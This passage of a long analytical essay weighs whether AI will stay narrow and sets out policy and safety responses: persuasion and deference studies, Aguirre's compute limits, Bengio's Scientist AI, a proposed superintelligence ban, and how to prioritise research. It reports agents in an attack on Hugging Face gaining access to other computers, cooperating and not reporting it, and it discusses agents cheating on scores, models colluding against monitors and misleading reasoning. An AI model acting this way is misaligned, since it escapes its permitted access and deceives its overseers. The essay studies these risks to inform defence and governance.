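If AI could change people's minds at will, opposition might never form. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, mostly about British political issues. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. AI moved listeners' views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters.

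The AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Listeners could barely tell which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. This fits Christiano's distinction between persuading people and helping them find out what is true.

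In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered participants a new choice.

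These participants had agreed to a conversation with someone trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait until a subject is relevant before arguing about it. They built an assistant that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Some of the people with the ordinary version then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

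| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though the attitude scale as a whole showed a slight effect. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up the policy were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys found no clear sign that the effect grew over time. The chatbot's users also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

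A determined company might have more influence than Velez and colleagues found. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept those instructions restrained, and gave users just four weeks to get to know it first. A model trained to persuade, or one that served as a lonely person's daily companion, could have a larger effect. But the two studies together suggest that AI's political influence is limited more by the difficulty of getting people's attention than by its skill at persuasion. That is reassuring about hidden campaigns, but less so about conversations that people start because they want advice, since the AI already has their attention.

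### Deferring to AI and losing practice

People who ask AI for advice may follow it even where it is unreliable. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question.

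In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, those with AI got 17% right, a slight improvement, while those without it got 33% right.

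These results show that people often fail to notice when they have moved from a subject AI handles well to one it doesn't. That mistake would be especially common in the narrow scenario, because AI would remain much better at some tasks than others. The researchers picked questions the model couldn't answer, so the results don't show that AI advice does harm on average.

Relying on AI can also leave people less able to work without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used AI solved 57% and the others 74%. But the comparison may have excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. In a larger experiment that fixed this, the gap was smaller, with 71% for those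 who had used AI and 77% for the others.

The loss was concentrated among people who had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, nearly the same share as people who had never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

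These experiments lasted minutes, and there is little evidence from real jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known study, which followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to look for bowel growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their hospitals introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that other measures of detection did not clearly decline. The study justifies further investigation, but it doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill.

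Losing a skill does little harm if people can always trust a machine to do the job, as with calculators and long division. The loss is more serious when people still have to catch the machine's mistakes. A doctor who can't find a growth without software won't notice when the software misses one. In Kasirzadeh's terms, society is then less able to repair accumulating damage.

### Whether the danger grows, shrinks or slows

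The argument that the danger would shrink depends on how much people would still be needed. Workers could bargain, officials could refuse orders, and no AI system could hold off a determined reform movement for years. People would also have more time to discover which measures are misleading.

The risk of slowly losing control could grow if AI lacks general agency, because AI would keep getting better at whatever institutions can score while remaining poor at much of what they can't. This could go on for a decade or more. Ngo pointed out that more general AI should be easier to train towards vague goals, so a world with only narrow AI would lack tools that might help a hospital pursue its patients' health instead of their satisfaction. A slow decline also gives people no single disaster to react to.

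A third possibility is that the narrow scenario only slows the process. Firms and governments would have the same reasons to replace people, but could do it in fewer jobs, and would resume once general agents arrived.

Drift towards measured goals probably grows, because it requires only narrow tools and managers who want good figures. Permanent loss of control, however, becomes much less likely while AI stays narrow, since Christiano's argument depends on AI that can plan over long periods and Kulveit's on AI that can replace most people. That protection ends if general agents arrive, so the permanent danger is mostly postponed. It could arrive sooner if the work that machines do badly turns out to need only a few experts.

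## Keeping AI narrow by choice

If a permanent loss of control requires general agents, people could prevent it by not building them. Supporters of this policy don't need to know whether AI would stay narrow by itself. They want governments to keep AI narrow until someone can show that a general agent would be safe, and people to use powerful AI tools in the meantime.

### Two properties out of three

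Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, argues for keeping AI narrow in "Engineering the future," a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least problematic, such as an auction-bidding program (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or AlphaGo (intelligence, though only at Go). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and he would prevent the development of systems with all three (keeping the "Gate" closed, in his terms).

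The appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, *Compute accounting technical details*, turns the idea into rules. Under these rules, a system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, complex tasks in the real world without much supervision. It has strong generality if it can do many things its developers didn't train it for, and strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The rules rely on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

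| Strong properties | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Siri | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | GPT-4 (generality) | Nothing | Perhaps a safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | MuZero, which taught itself several games (generality and intelligence) | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | AGI | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
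| Any, above the limits on computation | None yet named | Banned | Banned |

Under the Gate, a developer could therefore still release a system with all three properties after proving that people could control it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide such guarantees. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network.

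His line also differs from the one between narrow AI and general agency. An agent that could run a shop for a year, but was no better than an average shopkeeper at anything, would have only two of his three properties. The best coding agents of 2026 arguably have all three already, since they work for hours unaided, handle many subjects, and match experts at the tasks they do best.

### Limits on computation and liability for harm

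Aguirre's second barrier is easier to measure. He suggests a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A cluster working at the speed limit would take about four months to reach the training limit.

Developers could evade a simple limit by training a large model and then using its output to train a small one. Aguirre would therefore count the computation used to train the large model towards the small one's total. Under his plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the limit, and would require them to register runs above 10²⁵ operations. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants.

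Any fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 243 times the limit. Aguirre would let the agency lower the limit to compensate. That could work for language models, but if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn on a single gaming graphics card, no practical limit would be low enough to cover it.

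Aguirre also wants developers to pay for the harm their systems cause. For systems with all three properties, liability would be strict, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any company responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability rules would apply to a system that was weak, narrow, passive, provably safe, or trained and run with at most a tenth of the permitted computation.

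These exemptions give companies a financial reason to choose narrow designs, which a ban alone doesn't. This incentive would work best for accidents whose damages a company could afford to pay. No company could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

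It has two parts. The first proposes explanations, or theories, for the data it has seen and estimates how probable each one is. For a theory *T* and data *D*, it uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

A theory gains probability if it predicted the data well, and a simpler theory starts with a higher probability than a complicated one. The second part answers questions by combining the theories' answers, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

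*P*(answer | question, *D*) = Σ *P*(answer | question, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*)

Suppose the system starts with a 20% chance that a new drug works, and is then given trial results that are eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The chance that it works rises to 67%. If 70% of patients recover with a drug that works and 40% with one that doesn't, the system gives the next patient who takes the drug a 60% chance of recovery. It doesn't recommend the drug and has no preference about whether the patient takes it.

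An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and people have goals, flatter each other and lie. The Scientist AI would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as evidence and consider different explanations for it, such as that the writer was right, mistaken or trying to sell something. In principle each question has one correct probability, so a system trained only to find it could not favour answers for the results they bring about. More computation should bring it closer to that probability, making it safer as well as more accurate.

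Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate both calculations. Its errors may be largest in unfamiliar situations, where accuracy matters most. The 2025 paper presents a research plan, not a finished system. A convincing demonstration would be a model that gave accurate probabilities on new questions, did so even when a false answer would please the user, and was still about as good at science as ordinary models.

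Bengio would also use the system to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeded a threshold. The threshold would have to be very low. If it were one in 10,000, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day, each just under the threshold, would have nearly a 10% chance of causing serious harm each day. A threshold of one in a billion would cut that to one in a million, but nobody could check from experience whether estimates that small were accurate.

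### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their announcement earlier that month cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems that can devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

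The first definition was originally broader and would have banned AGI too. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first of the six listed in the bill is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

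Reason mainly criticizes the bill for covering AI that companies already use. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would ban building, possessing or funding such a system, and people could go to prison for reckless as well as deliberate violations. As written, it could apply to someone who had downloaded a capable open model.

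The sponsors could answer that the bill is meant to cover existing systems. Sanders thinks companies whose leaders admit they are losing control shouldn't be allowed to go further, and a pause that exempted the most advanced models would achieve little. But the ban on precursor traits, unlike a pause on new work, would make present products illegal with no end date. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, which suggests the sponsors want something narrower than their list.

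The list also doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones, since a system could have any of these five traits without general agency. A model that designs viruses has no plans, and a tool that finds software flaws may act only when asked. There are good reasons to restrict both, but the bill would treat them as steps towards superintelligence.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That target would be more precise, although the current bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

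### Where a law could draw the line

Any such law has to deal with models that can be used both as passive advisers and as agents. The same Claude model can answer a question in a chat window and work for hours as a coding agent. If the law covers only finished products, a company could sell the model as a passive adviser and leave its customers to turn it into an agent. Aguirre's definition of autonomy therefore includes whatever a system "can easily be made to perform", and the sponsors' early summary used similar words.

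That raises the problem of defining "easy". A regulator could give skilled testers a week and a fixed budget to build the best agent they can from a model, then test that agent on unfamiliar projects. But the result would depend on the testers. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% when only the setup changed, so if the legal limit were 80%, whether the model was legal would depend on which setup the testers used.

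The best reply is that laws often draw lines through a continuous range. American law counts a gun as a machine gun if someone could readily restore it to fire automatically, and courts have managed to apply the word "readily". Regulators could also require the developer to prove that a model is hard to convert, as in the safety cases Aguirre proposes.

But unlike guns, models can become easier to convert every few months. A model could pass the test in January and fail it in June because somebody had published better software for running agents. Regulators could retest models that a company runs on its own computers and withdraw permission for those that fail. They couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, so the policy probably requires strict limits on releasing general models. Aguirre accepts such limits because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

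Lawmakers could draw a much clearer line by regulating what systems are trained on. A system trained only on proteins can't run a business, whatever software people add to it. A law that allowed superhuman ability only in such specialized systems would be fairly easy to enforce, but it would rule out the general models behind most of today's products, including the models that proved the theorems of 2026. A law that allowed general models but banned general agents would be hard to enforce.

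### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio's design faces a similar objection. A short program could ask the Scientist AI which of several actions would most probably achieve a goal, carry out the best one, report the result and ask again. For a goal *G*, it would choose the action *a* that maximizes

*P*(*G* | *a*, everything seen so far)

If the predictor gave one sales email a 3% chance of winning a customer and another a 5% chance, the program would send the second. Together they would pursue customers, though neither has that goal by itself. Companies have already built agents by putting language models in loops like this.

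Bengio's supporters can reasonably answer that this loop reduces the risk of accidents because its goal comes from a person, who can read it, change it or stop the program. The predictor has no aims to hide, so it should give honest warnings if someone asks whether the next action would be dangerous. That would be much better than an agent whose aims nobody knows. The loop might also be a clumsy agent, because it can only choose from actions somebody thinks of and has to query the predictor about each one.

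The answer is weaker if the predictor is very good. The program could also query it for actions, and a superhuman predictor could identify which long plan was most likely to work. A badly chosen goal would then produce the dangers of an ordinary agent, because the loop would seek access or money whenever that raised the probability of success. Releasing the predictor would therefore be unsafe, even though having no goals of its own makes it safer to build.

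The developer would therefore need to guard the model, limit what users could ask and refuse to answer questions that served as steps in a forbidden plan. Narrow tools require these precautions against misuse anyway. The two proposals are also in tension. Aguirre welcomes smart, general, passive "oracles", but his legal definition counts any autonomy that someone could easily add. A superhuman Scientist AI with a ten-line loop would have all three of the properties he names, so it would need the strictest safeguards he proposes.

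### Whether narrow tools would bring the cures

Aguirre thinks people would lose little under this policy, which would make it easier to accept. He argues that biologists and chemists already exist, so medicine needs better tools for them more than it needs artificial biologists. Karl von Wendt similarly argues in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* that specialized AI could provide most of what people hope to get from AGI.

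One reader of that essay compared general AI to stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue but are especially likely to cause cancer. The body keeps only about one stem cell for every 150 million specialized cells. The comparison supports limiting the number of general systems more than banning them, since a body with no stem cells would soon die.

The main objection is that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Daniel Castro of ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, makes this argument, among others, and called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". A general agent could run a laboratory day and night, notice an unexpected result and change the whole project without waiting for a scientist, as a tool would have to.

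How much general agents would add to narrow tools depends on which steps of the work take the most time. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test in patients. If narrow tools cut discovery to one year, the drug arrives after seven years. A general agent that made discovery instantaneous would save only one more year unless it could also shorten the trials. General agents would bring a larger benefit in fields with too few skilled people to use the narrow tools, and in work such as administration, where most of the saving comes from employing fewer people. These benefits are also why companies will keep pressing to build general agents.

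Aguirre admits that cures would come more slowly and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can build AGI later, once it is safe, and that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards. But people who die during the delay would miss them. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would have prevented every death, a five-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths, or nearly 4% of everyone alive. On that extreme assumption, and counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than four percentage points. If AGI would have prevented one death in ten, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

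Carlsmith's original figures imply a risk of about 8% once someone can build dangerous agents, although some of the catastrophes he counts would not kill everyone. Anyone who thinks the risk is that high should probably favour waiting, as long as researchers use the time to make agents safer and most countries take part. At a risk of one in a thousand, they should not favour waiting unless they give great weight to future generations or expect AGI to save few lives.

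## How safety priorities would change

Researchers and their funders have to choose what safety work to do without knowing how long AI will stay narrow or whether governments will delay general agents. Methods for controlling agents might be vital, or they might go unused for years. Repairing hospital software would help in either case, but it might not prevent the worst disasters.

### Weighing one kind of work against another

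Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which powerful AI arrives early or late, and weights the impact of a strategy in each scenario by that scenario's probability. The same rule can compare a world in which general agents arrive soon with one in which AI stays narrow for a decade or more. The value *V* of an extra year of work is

*V* = *P*(general) × *R*(general) + *P*(narrow) × *R*(narrow)

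where *P* is the probability of each world and *R* is the amount of risk that the work would remove in it.

The figures in this table are invented. "Aligning agents" means making sure that they pursue the aims people intend.

| Work | Risk removed if general agents arrive soon | Risk removed if AI stays narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning agents | 2 | 0.1 |
| Defending against misuse | 0.5 | 0.8 |

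If the two worlds are equally likely, a year of alignment work removes 1.05 units of risk on average and a year of misuse defence removes 0.65. If the narrow world is 90% likely, the figures are 0.29 and 0.77. Misuse defence removes more risk once the probability *p* of the narrow world exceeds about 68%, the point where 2 − 1.9*p* equals 0.5 + 0.3*p*. Someone could therefore think that AI will probably stay narrow and still put alignment first.

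The rule applies only to the next year of work, because the first researchers in a field usually make the easiest improvements. Suppose that four times as much effort on either kind of work brings only twice the benefit. The best share for alignment is then 72% at even odds, 50% when the narrow world is 68% likely, and 12% when it is 90% likely. A small change in the forecast would no longer justify moving everyone from one field to the other.

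### If the narrow period is only a stage

So far the example ignores what happens after the narrow period. If general agents arrive in 2040, some of the alignment work that people do now will still be useful. Let *f* be the chance that general agents eventually follow a narrow period, and *d* the share of today's work that would still be useful by then. The total risk removed in the narrow world is then

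*R*(narrow) + *f* × *d* × *R*(general)

If there is an 80% chance that agents follow, and half of the alignment work is still useful when they do, alignment work removes 0.9 units in the narrow world and misuse defence removes 1.0. Misuse defence now comes first only if the narrow world is at least 94% likely. If just a tenth of the alignment work stayed useful, the threshold would be 72%. If all of it did, alignment would come first at any probability.

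The answer therefore depends heavily on how quickly alignment research goes out of date. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes doubts that research on the peculiarities of language models would remain central if a different kind of AI transformed the world. Older questions would still matter, such as why an agent might seek power or learn the wrong goal from its training. In 2023, he noticed that many safety researchers thought it at least 50% likely that language models were not the route to transformative AI, yet worked as if language models certainly were.

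Unfinished research may also stay useful for longer than it seems. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* points out that people could hand even a very incomplete research programme to future AI systems that do research, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. The essay is about AI that arrives soon, but the argument is at least as strong for narrow AI, because a system that proves theorems brilliantly but chooses poor questions would benefit a great deal from a list of good ones.

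Nobody will know in advance when AI will stop being narrow. Alexander's rough calculation in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance of a major new method within three to five years. If everyone knew that AI would stay narrow for ten years, most alignment work could wait. Forethought notes that longer timelines give people time to gather resources and understand the problem better, but Byrnes thinks people should work frantically on alignment even if transformative AI is many decades away.

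The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He warned that this uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to plan for whichever date is most convenient. He thinks governments should prepare for it to arrive early and also start on treaties and technical methods that may take many years.

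### Agents that might not seek power

General agents might also be less dangerous than the example assumes. The researcher Corin Katzke asks separately whether transformative AI will consist of agents by default and whether such agents would seek power by default. The possible answers to the two questions combine into four scenarios.

| | Agents would seek power | Agents wouldn't seek power |
|---|---|---|
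| AI consists of agents by default | Don't build transformative AI | Treat AI as a collaborator, consider whether it has moral claims, and concentrate on other dangers |
| AI doesn't consist of agents by default | Don't build agents, and use AI services to develop defences against them quickly | Treat AI as a tool, and concentrate on dangers such as misuse |

The narrow scenario is closest to the bottom row. If agents would seek power, a single developer who built one anyway could endanger everyone. If 100 groups could build such an agent and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 87%. Defenders would then have to prepare for agents even though nearly everyone used tools.

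Katzke's advice doesn't fully apply to narrow AI, because he assumes AI that is superhuman at every important task. Narrow AI might be poor at the defensive work that the bottom-left scenario requires. Katzke accepts that agency and power-seeking come in degrees. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access to other computers without any known long-term goal, so they don't clearly belong in any of the four boxes.

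### What each kind of work would be worth

The next table compares the value of each kind of work in a narrow world with its value if general agents arrive soon.

| Work | If AI stays narrow | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against misuse | Gains value | People can supply the planning that tools lack |
| Access controls | Keep their value as a delay | Dangerous tools still exist, but rivals soon build similar ones |
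| Checking AI output | Gains value | People depend for longer on AI with uneven abilities |
| Training that doesn't reward gaming the score | Keeps its value | Cheating requires little agency |
| Human judgement when using AI advice | Gains value | People still make most of the important decisions |
| Limits on concentrated power | Keep their value | Rulers still need officials, but can watch them more closely |
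| Tests for emerging general agency | Gain value | They show when to change priorities |
| Alignment of long-term agents | Loses value, but much less if agents follow later | Few such agents exist yet |

Toner thinks lasting jaggedness makes defence more urgent. If AI improved at everything at about the same rate, defenders might reasonably wait for a stronger model to help with biodefence, cyberdefence or AI safety research. If progress is jagged, these defensive abilities may lag behind the ones attackers use, so she wants people to develop them now so that they become some of AI's strengths. If Reed is right about how AI improves, someone would have to build practice tasks for this work, because getting better at finding flaws in software may not make AI better at updating a hospital's computers.

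AI may eventually favour defenders in cybersecurity by making software cheap to maintain. Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the example of the typesetting program TeX in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* TeX's author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, so the program now has almost none. Most companies put new features first because customers pay for them, but Barak expects that to change if AI can fix bugs for almost nothing.

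Access controls give defenders time to make such repairs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the leading companies. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes limits on nuclear weapons enforceable. But even a few months can matter. If similar models become public six months after the first one, a software company that needs four months to repair its products finishes in time, and a hospital that needs a year is exposed for six months instead of 12.

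Controls can also deter people. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to misuse an American model. He may as well try if the worst outcome is a refusal, but he has much more to lose if the company might detect him and expose the whole plan. Deterrence works only while the model runs on the company's computers, since nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

### Checking the work and the scores

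If AI stayed narrow, people would spend years relying on systems whose mistakes are hard to predict. Toner thinks this is a good sign for AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI without assuming that it has good aims. People and weaker systems have a better chance of containing an AI that still has serious weaknesses.

Barak gives a reason to think AI can help with the monitoring. He describes today's failures as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may do its task badly or break rules to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. A second model assigned to catch those failures should then have no reason to collude with the first, so developers can catch more failures by adding monitors. Extra monitors would achieve nothing if the models shared a hidden goal.

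The July attack mostly fits this description, because the agents were trying to pass their test. But hundreds of them cooperated, and METR found none that reported the activity to people. Developers therefore can't assume that one agent will report another unless reporting is its task.

People can also check a model's written reasoning, as METR did after the attack. Ord considers readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He told Wiblin that research that made AI more capable but its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. Readable reasoning helps in both worlds, though a model skilled at deception might learn to write misleading reasoning.

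Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat by giving half credit for an honest report of failure. An agent with only a 2% chance of completing a task honestly otherwise has almost nothing to lose by cheating. Half credit raises its expected score for honesty to 0.51, so cheating improves the score only if its chance of success is above 51%. The drawback is that an agent also rewarded for saving time may report failure without trying, because a real attempt at a task this hard raises its expected score only from 0.50 to 0.51. The developer therefore has to check some of those reports.

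This kind of training is useful whether or not general agents arrive. While AI remains narrow, the training reduces cheating and slows the drift towards misleading measures. If agents later become more general, their developers will have some experience of training systems without teaching them to deceive.

### Advisers, officials and rulers

If AI stays jagged, Toner expects teams of people and AI to remain important for quite a long time, because people can handle what AI does badly. Safety researchers would then need to study how the whole team performs, including when people trust the model and when they overrule it. A model that is right 95% of the time can still lead a doctor to make worse decisions in the other 5% of cases. Simple measures might help, such as showing users how often the model has been right on similar questions and asking for their own answer before they see the model's.

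Toner is also interested in what happens when powerful people take advice from AI. When she asked her conference audience who used it for advice on important matters, nearly everyone raised a hand. If many ministers consulted the same few models, a bias too small to notice in one decision could affect thousands of decisions. Better AI advice would be valuable whether or not AI developed general agency, but people would depend on it for longer if AI couldn't take over the decisions.

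Limits on concentrated power would need to cover officials who use AI as well as the companies that build it. Barak worries that if a government told AI tax inspectors to go after its opponents, none would ever resign or leak a document. He doesn't want to rely on the AI to refuse, partly because a model inside a secret agency may have too little information to detect that it is helping someone seize power. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for a company to design a model that could decide to leak state secrets.

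Barak would instead give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own. An AI inspector could read far more documents than any person, and an agency might let it see secrets because its memory could be erased afterwards. Inspectors wouldn't need general agency, so narrow AI could do the job. But a government that controlled what the inspectors could see or report could still hide its misconduct.

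### Knowing when the narrow period ends

A good test for general agency is most valuable when people are least sure what to do. In the original example, either choice removes an average of 0.70 units of risk at the 68% threshold. If a test showed whether AI would stay narrow, people could always choose the better work and remove an average of 1.18 units, about two-thirds more. If they were already 95% sure that AI would stay narrow, the same test would improve the result by less than 10%.

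A test is useful only if it gives people enough time to respond. That probably means giving unreleased models unfamiliar projects that last for months, and recording how much human help the models need. Funders would also have to keep supporting some alignment researchers for as long as AI remains narrow, because a new team might take years to train.

Reed doubts that policymakers should focus on how companies use their unreleased models. He expects new abilities to come from using AI throughout the economy, which would make customers and their data more important. Even if he is right about that, the first serious accidents could come from companies' internal work. The hack of Hugging Face is a strong reason to keep watching that work, since a prototype that OpenAI hadn't planned to release was mainly responsible.

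His other advice is more useful in the narrow world. He thinks organizations with records of real economic activity have much more power than they realize, and mentions Ukraine as a country that already uses it. A hospital network could refuse to share its records unless the AI developer accepted outside audits. Europe, which has a long history of science and industry, might gain more influence this way than by trying to build the strongest model. The hospital network would have less bargaining power if AI came to need less data, or if a rival network shared its records without conditions.

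### Control and distribution

Barak mainly warns that a precaution against one danger can worsen another. People who fear misuse favour control, for example by giving only trusted organizations access to the best AI, while those who fear concentrated power favour giving everyone access.

He sketches a disaster that nobody intends. Job losses turn the public against AI, and opposition slows the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack. To prevent further misuse, the US government stops the general release of new models, so the best systems serve only AI research and national security. This restriction helps to cause a war, because China responds with a secret programme of its own and eventually one side strikes first, believing it has a temporary lead.

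The weighting rule can count such side effects as negative numbers. Suppose that limiting the best models to a few organizations removes 1 unit of risk if general agents arrive soon, but adds 0.5 by concentrating power if AI stays narrow. The policy then reduces risk on average only if AI is less than 67% likely to stay narrow. These figures are also invented, but they show how two people who agree about a policy's effects can still disagree about whether to adopt it.

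In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work. Sharing models openly increases competition and helps defenders, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Restricting them might contain a superintelligence, but then many products would depend on a few models. They compare this dependence to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect a huge number of them.

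Barak would balance restricting AI against strengthening defences differently for each danger. In cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers. In biology, he would restrict what models answer for now and use the time to build physical defences. This is more sensible than one policy for all AI, and it would be easiest to carry out with a separate tool for each job. When the same general model can repair software and advise on viruses, the company has to control what each user can do with it.

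His weakest argument is that AI reliable enough for national security, or for training its successor, should be reliable enough to offer the public safely. A billion users will include people who try to misuse the model, as he partly acknowledges, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access. But he is right that secret uses can hide failures that millions of ordinary users would notice.

### Work that both sides support

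In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, who expect much faster change. Despite this disagreement, both sides want independent audits, whistleblower protection, more alignment research and governments that understand the technology. They also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

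Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how long these measures would be enough. They expect that much of managing AI will rely on controls other than alignment. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so solving alignment will be essential. But both recommend treating every current system as possibly misaligned, which is also a good rule if AI remains narrow.

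Governments could start on this work without knowing how AI will develop. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends 23 measures. It looked for policies that would help even if rapid automation and its dangers proved unlikely. Its list includes better defences against cyberattacks and disease, technology for verifying what data centres are doing, and at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten years of that budget would cost $840 million, but would save $1 billion on average if it cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

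Some items on the list would be controversial. IFP wants tighter export controls on AI chips to give the United States more time to manage the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such controls a modest step, but think they do much less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Someone who mainly fears an arms race might oppose them altogether.

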